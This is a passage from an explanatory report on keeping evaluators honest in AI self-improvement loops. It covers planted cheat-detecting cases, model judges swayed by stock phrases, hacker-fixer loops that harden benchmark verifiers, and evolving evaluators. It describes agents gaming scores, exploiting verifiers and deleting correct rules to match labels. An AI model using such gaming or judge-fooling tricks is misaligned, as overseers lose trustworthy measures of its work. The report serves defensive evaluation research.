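6. The orchestrator applies the patch and runs the training cases again. It keeps the patch only if the pass rate has not fallen. For the hidden cases it records the overall pass rate and nothing else, and it raises a warning if the training score rises while the hidden score doesn't.

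PROCTOR also uses *planted cases*, which no honest agent can pass. In the sorting example, the engineer could store 1, 3, 2 as the "correct" answer for the list 3, 1, 2. An honest routine returns 1, 2, 3 and fails, so a routine that passes has almost certainly obtained the stored answer. A perfect score therefore triggers an audit. The idea came from a mistake in one of the 47 contract cases. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation, and the cheating runs were exposed when they passed it.

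A planted case takes little effort to add and can expose a leak that the engineer has not thought of. But it should not count towards the selection score, because counting it would reward the candidates it is meant to expose. The proposer shouldn't see the failure either, or it may try to "fix" it, as one loop did when it deleted correct tax rules to match a wrong label. An agent could also escape detection by failing a suspicious case on purpose.

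### How well did the remedy work?

Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher cannot tell from reading a patch how the agent will behave with it, so the re-run in step 6 was essential.

The other seven rejections are less impressive than they look. Two occurred because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples while the mechanical check allowed only one. Another was the deleted rubric, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught. The total number of rejections also doesn't show how many bad changes were accepted.

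PROCTOR has a larger gap on suites where a model judge decides whether an answer is correct. The re-run in step 6 uses the same judge, so explanations full of terms the judge rewards would raise the pass rate on both training and hidden cases. No mechanical check tests for such explanations. Only the Teacher, which is also a model judge, might object to them.

The study has one author, covers one family of models and reports single runs. Its suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. Wahi treats this as the study's one defensible sign that an improvement carried over to new cases, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to two cases. The failures are more convincing than the success rates, because a single example is enough to show that a loop can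 promote a prompt with no rubric.

### Controlled tests of judges

In controlled tests, other researchers have found that superficial wording can sway judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges marked replies as correct when they contained only a symbol or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. Training a judge on additional examples made this much less common. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that such replies fooled leading models from several developers, and that positive emojis can make a judge more likely to call a text harmless.

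Judges can also miss substantive flaws. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,858 pairs of experiment plans, each made up of a plan from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one deliberate flaw. Models had to pick the sounder plan, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude Opus 5 was right 77.9% of the time. A human check suggests that about 86% of the pairs are valid, so faulty pairs may account for some of the model's errors.

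The models erred by favouring flawed plans that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and their choices depended heavily on the order in which the plans were presented. An engineer can cancel much of the order effect by showing each pair of plans in both orders and averaging the results, but this doesn't remove the preference for specific-looking plans, which a loop could exploit by adding detail to a flawed experiment.

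### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

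The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Even the 60% may be mostly luck. If all 19 models had guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, which is some evidence of skill.

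Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on this benchmark.

The models did worst at comparing proposals that answered the same research question, which is the comparison a loop needs most because its candidates all attempt the same task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models put too much weight on how closely a proposal answered the question, although they had been instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

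The human figure also needs care, because the researchers had discussions in pairs and the models did not. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. In the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after discussion. A reader estimated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that agrees with the researchers may still be wrong.

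### What a judge can see that a test can't

Mechanical scoring also produces errors, some of which a model judge can avoid. In Wahi's compliance suites, agents had to quote the offending part of a contract. A program counted the words that the agent's quotation shared with the reference passage, divided that by the number of words appearing in either, and passed the answer if the score was at least 0.5. If the reference has 40 words and the agent quotes only the 15 that break the rule, the score is 15/40, or 0.375, and a correct answer fails. A model judge could pass this answer because the quotation contains the violation.

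Mechanical checks cannot answer some questions. A 12-month limit in a contract-reviewing prompt may come from company policy, or the loop may have derived it from three failed cases. The rule reads the same either way, so deciding whether it will hold for other contracts takes judgement. In a loop with thousands of rounds, a person cannot make every such decision.

Judges can also learn a particular person's standards. *TIGER* (2026) trained *reward models*, which predict how a person would rate something, on individual researchers' ratings of research ideas. For two PhD researchers, the models trained on their own ratings picked the idea they preferred in 77% and 80% of pairs. A model trained on the other researcher's ratings scored 75%, while models trained on ratings by language models scored between 46% and 67%. An engineer who wants a judge with human taste should therefore collect human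 ratings. But these accuracies were measured on validation ratings, so they don't show how accurate a reward model stays once a search has optimised ideas against it.

### Auditing finished work

A model judge is safer as a check for gaming than as the score being optimised. In *EvilGenie*, a judge detected clear cases of gaming well, but the agents did not receive its verdicts while they worked.

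Suppose a judge misses 1% of gamed solutions. If the engineer uses it once, on the winner of a finished search, it has a 99% chance of catching a gamed winner. If the judge instead checks every candidate during the search, and the proposer produces 300 gamed candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That candidate may then win because of its inflated score. This assumes the judge's errors are independent. If they follow a pattern, a proposer that reads the judge's comments may need far fewer attempts to get a gamed candidate through.

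An auditor becomes part of the score when its objections go back to the proposer. In PROCTOR, the Optimizer can revise a rejected patch up to three times, with access to the Teacher's earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at getting the Teacher's approval.

If no other score is available, an engineer can use one judge to guide the search and a second to check only the winner. The proposer should not see the second judge's verdict, and a rejection should not simply trigger another attempt. The second judge should also come from a different model family, but this is only a partial safeguard, because the same empty phrases fooled judges from several developers. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the outputs, including some that both judges approved.

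## Can the evaluator be repaired while the search runs?

Suppose the engineer discovers in round 60 of 100 that the sorting evaluator never checks for missing numbers. If the evaluator is left unfixed, the remaining 40 rounds will reward routines that drop numbers. A patch stops this, but the archive still holds scores from the old evaluator, which can't be compared with the new ones.

Repeatedly changing the evaluator adds another risk. If a model writes each new evaluator, and the loop selects evaluators that give its current candidates high scores, the evaluators will increasingly reward whatever the search already does well. The engineer therefore has to check every new version against something the search cannot change, such as human decisions or real measurements.

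### Bookkeeping after a patch

Version 1 of the sorting evaluator checks only the order of the numbers. Version 2 also checks that none are missing and gives zero to a routine that fails on even one list. The archive holds four routines.

| Routine | Written from | Behaviour | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting routine | Sorts correctly in 50 ms | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | A | Drops repeated numbers, takes 25 ms | 8.0 | 0 |
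| C | B | Also drops them, takes 20 ms | 10.0 | 0 |
| D | B | Restores the repeated numbers, takes 40 ms | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the engineer patches the evaluator but keeps the old scores, C remains the incumbent, and no legitimate routine is likely to beat it. Deleting all of B's descendants would also be a mistake, because one of them, D, sorts correctly and is the best legitimate routine. Re-scoring the candidates with the patched evaluator removes B and C and makes D the incumbent. A loop that stores only its incumbent would have discarded D because it scored lower than B, so it's worth keeping the code of rejected candidates.

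The loop should store each score with the evaluator's version number and the candidate's outputs. Version 2 can then check the stored outputs for missing numbers without rerunning any routine, although a patch to the timing code would require new runs. The loop also has to recalculate anything it derived from the old scores, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's ratings of agents by their descendants. The proposer's prompt needs updating too if it still presents C as the best example.

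Re-scoring a large archive can take a lot of computation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work in a loop where model judges evolve alongside the agents they grade. The loop labels each score with the judges that affected it. When a new judge replaces an old one, the loop deletes only the scores that depended on the old judge, and it re-scores an earlier agent only if the search returns to it. The new judge reads the agent's stored outputs, so the agent doesn't have to repeat its tasks.

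The loop changes evaluators only at set points, which become further apart as the search goes on. With one score per round, re-scoring the whole archive after rounds 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 takes 127 extra scorings in a 100-round run, compared with 550 for re-scoring after every tenth round. The doubling schedule suits planned upgrades, but an engineer who finds an exploit in round 65 shouldn't wait until the next set point, round 128, to patch it.

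Iacob and colleagues also tried keeping the outdated scores. As the old scores accumulated, the loop stopped replacing its judge and kept returning to the same agents.

### The hacker-fixer loop

An evaluator that has already survived attacks should need fewer repairs during a search. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many existing evaluators are vulnerable. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents without doing the work. The models could read the task but not the *verifier*, the code that decides whether a solution passes. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

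The researchers then automated the repair with three agents:

1. The *hacker* tries to pass without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts, and if all fail, the loop stops.
2. The *fixer* reads the successful attack and patches the verifier to reject it.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If the patched verifier rejects its solution, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again.

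The loop allows up to ten rounds of attack and repair per task. Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. Stronger models then attacked the repaired verifier without having seen it, either with no hints or with a description of a published exploit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
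| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with published exploits | 50% | 39% |

The KernelBench attacks all targeted one task, but the 100 tasks in that set share a verifier. Terminal Bench is harder to protect because each of its 77 tasks has its own tests.

The patched KernelBench verifier runs the candidate and the reference program in separate processes. It saves clean copies of important functions before loading the candidate, waits for the graphics processor to finish all its work before stopping the clock, and uses random seeds that the candidate can't predict. The fixers shared patches between tasks, and the final verifier for the tested task used patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

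Repairs worked much better when the hacker could read the verifier's code. Without patch sharing, published exploits still worked in 52% of attempts if the hacker had not seen the code, but in only 2% if it had. The hacker without access stopped finding exploits by round 2, while the one with access kept finding them until round 8. With patch sharing, the success rate of published exploits was 6% without access and 0% with it. It is therefore better to let the hacker read the verifier, even when the code is hidden from the proposer.

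All the experiments together cost about $5,000 in model calls. The main KernelBench runs also used eight H200 graphics processors for about 48 hours.

### When a patch rejects honest work

To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard method for loading custom kernels, so the loop didn't detect patches that blocked the method. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

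After the researchers showed it one of the rejected solutions, the fixer relaxed two checks. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and it still stopped every attack. But when the researchers relaxed the same checks in the verifier from round 5, the success rate of Gemini's unhinted attacks rose from 0% to 61%. An engineer who relaxes a check should therefore repeat the earlier attacks.

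On Terminal Bench, the share of honest solutions that passed fell from 76% to 65% even with a model as the solver. In one task, the fixer required a program's intermediate calculations to match a reference, which ruled out some legitimate alternatives. In a self-improvement loop, a patch like this could make it look as if the search had stopped finding improvements.

### Evaluators that evolve

Other systems have a language model write the evaluator. One reason is speed. Testing a fast-charging method on physical battery cells, for example, takes about four days. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses *proxy evaluators*, programs that quickly predict the result of a slow test.

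A proxy that never changes can mislead the search badly. In one experiment, a search followed the predictions of a proxy fitted to variants of a fluorescent protein close to the natural version. As the search moved to more distant variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

Janus refits its proxies after each batch of real results and re-scores the candidates still waiting for evaluation. The proxies decide only which candidates receive a real evaluation, and no candidate joins the population without one. A bad proxy can therefore waste evaluations or cause a good candidate to be passed over, but it can't make a bad candidate win. Janus also sends some candidates for real evaluation without ranking them, to catch good ones that score too low on all the proxies.

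On five design tasks, Janus reached 99% of an ordinary loop's final improvement with 59% fewer real evaluations on average. For battery charging, it needed 32 real evaluations instead of 82. These "real" evaluations were simulations, so Janus would not correct a flaw in the simulator.

In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) settle the evaluator before the search begins. Their loop evolves programs that control a robot arm or a simulated household agent. It runs the starting program ten times, and a model writes eight scoring programs for these runs. A model judge votes ten times to choose the best one, and the model writes variations of it. After five rounds, they freeze the winning scoring program for the whole search.

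The final control programs completed the task in 97% of robot-arm runs and 100% of household runs. When the researchers did not evolve the scoring program, the success rate was zero in both settings. They measured success with a separate check that the search did not use. Among the candidates selected in each round, the evolved score correlated well with success (0.92 for the robot arm and 0.87 for the household agent).

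The evolved score worked in these two cases, but the loop chose it with little evidence that it matched actual success. The judge had the starting program's success rate, but that rate was the same for all eight scoring programs, so it could not help distinguish between them. If a later control program had scored well because of a flaw in the frozen score, only the separate check would have revealed it.

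The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judge only if the new one does better on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. For a judge that reviews scientific papers, the anchor is a set of human decisions to accept or reject. When Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers. Human-written papers in the same data had an acceptance rate of 50%.

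The anchor limits drift but doesn't eliminate it. If a judge's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within 2 percentage points of its exact accuracy, a replacement judge can be up to 4 points less accurate than its predecessor, and these losses could add up over several replacements. The anchor also contains no papers written by the loop's own agents, so it can't directly measure whether a judge favours them. An ordinary search with fixed evaluators produced a reviewer that accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

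To counter this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine also rewards new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both machine-written and human-written papers. It agreed with human decisions on 80% of held-out papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the ordinary search. No human expert judged the quality of the machine-written papers, so it is unclear whether they deserved the same acceptance rate as the human-written ones.

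A panel of four model reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the loop's best writer, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the ordinary search. The gap could partly reflect a weakness that the four models share. Coding gives firmer evidence because tests decide the result. On 28 held-out tasks, the evolved agent solved 82.1% and the ordinary search's agent 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks.

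The reference set that anchors an evaluator can be very small. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve a metric to agree with ten reference items and audit it against a separate set that the loop never reads.

### Does patching only remove known exploits?

Repairing a known error can be much easier than finding it. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had models write evaluators for 30 tasks that involve organising and editing files. After a search with the language model GLM-5.2, the evaluators accepted 21 results, but the benchmark's own verifier rejected three of them. One task was to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five.

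For each error, VeriEvolve compared the false result with a correct one from a stronger model and created pairs of test cases, one with the difference and one without. The revised evaluator had to classify these correctly, reject the earlier false results and give the same verdict as before on every older case. This fixed all three evaluators and used less than 1% of this stage's tokens. Repeating the searches used the rest, after which GLM-5.2 solved one of the three tasks.

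But VeriEvolve needed the benchmark's verifier to identify the three errors. Li and colleagues considered flagging every accepted result that differed from the stronger model's. This would have flagged all three errors, but also 10 of the 18 correct results.

The hacker-fixer loop finds exploits without such a verifier, but only those its hacker can produce. On Terminal Bench, it worked better against model-generated attacks than against exploits that people had published. Zhong and colleagues argue that this matters less when the hacker and the agent under test are similar models, because they are likely to find the same exploits. This is reasonable, but the hacker gets at most about 30 attempts per task, while a long search may make thousands of proposals.

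Even the zero success rates on KernelBench are uncertain, since the true rate could still be as high as 6% when all 49 attacks fail. The attackers also received no scores, so the researchers could test the same submissions against every version of the verifier. By contrast, a proposer in a self-improvement loop sees a score each round and can build on a partial success. Anthropic's automated researchers had such feedback and gamed their score in ways nobody had predicted.

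The objection is weaker against patches that remove a whole class of exploits. Running the candidate in a separate process protects the scorer's memory even from attacks that no one has thought of yet, and exact arithmetic similarly prevents exploits that rely on rounding errors. A patch that looks for one suspicious function name stops only the programs that use that name. When an exploit appears during a search, the engineer should therefore look for the assumption that made it possible before asking a fixer to block that one program.

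Sometimes no patch to the verifier will work. One Terminal Bench task asks for a file to be overwritten several times so that nobody can recover it. The result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the container, so the engineer would have to give the verifier access to the underlying storage or drop the task.
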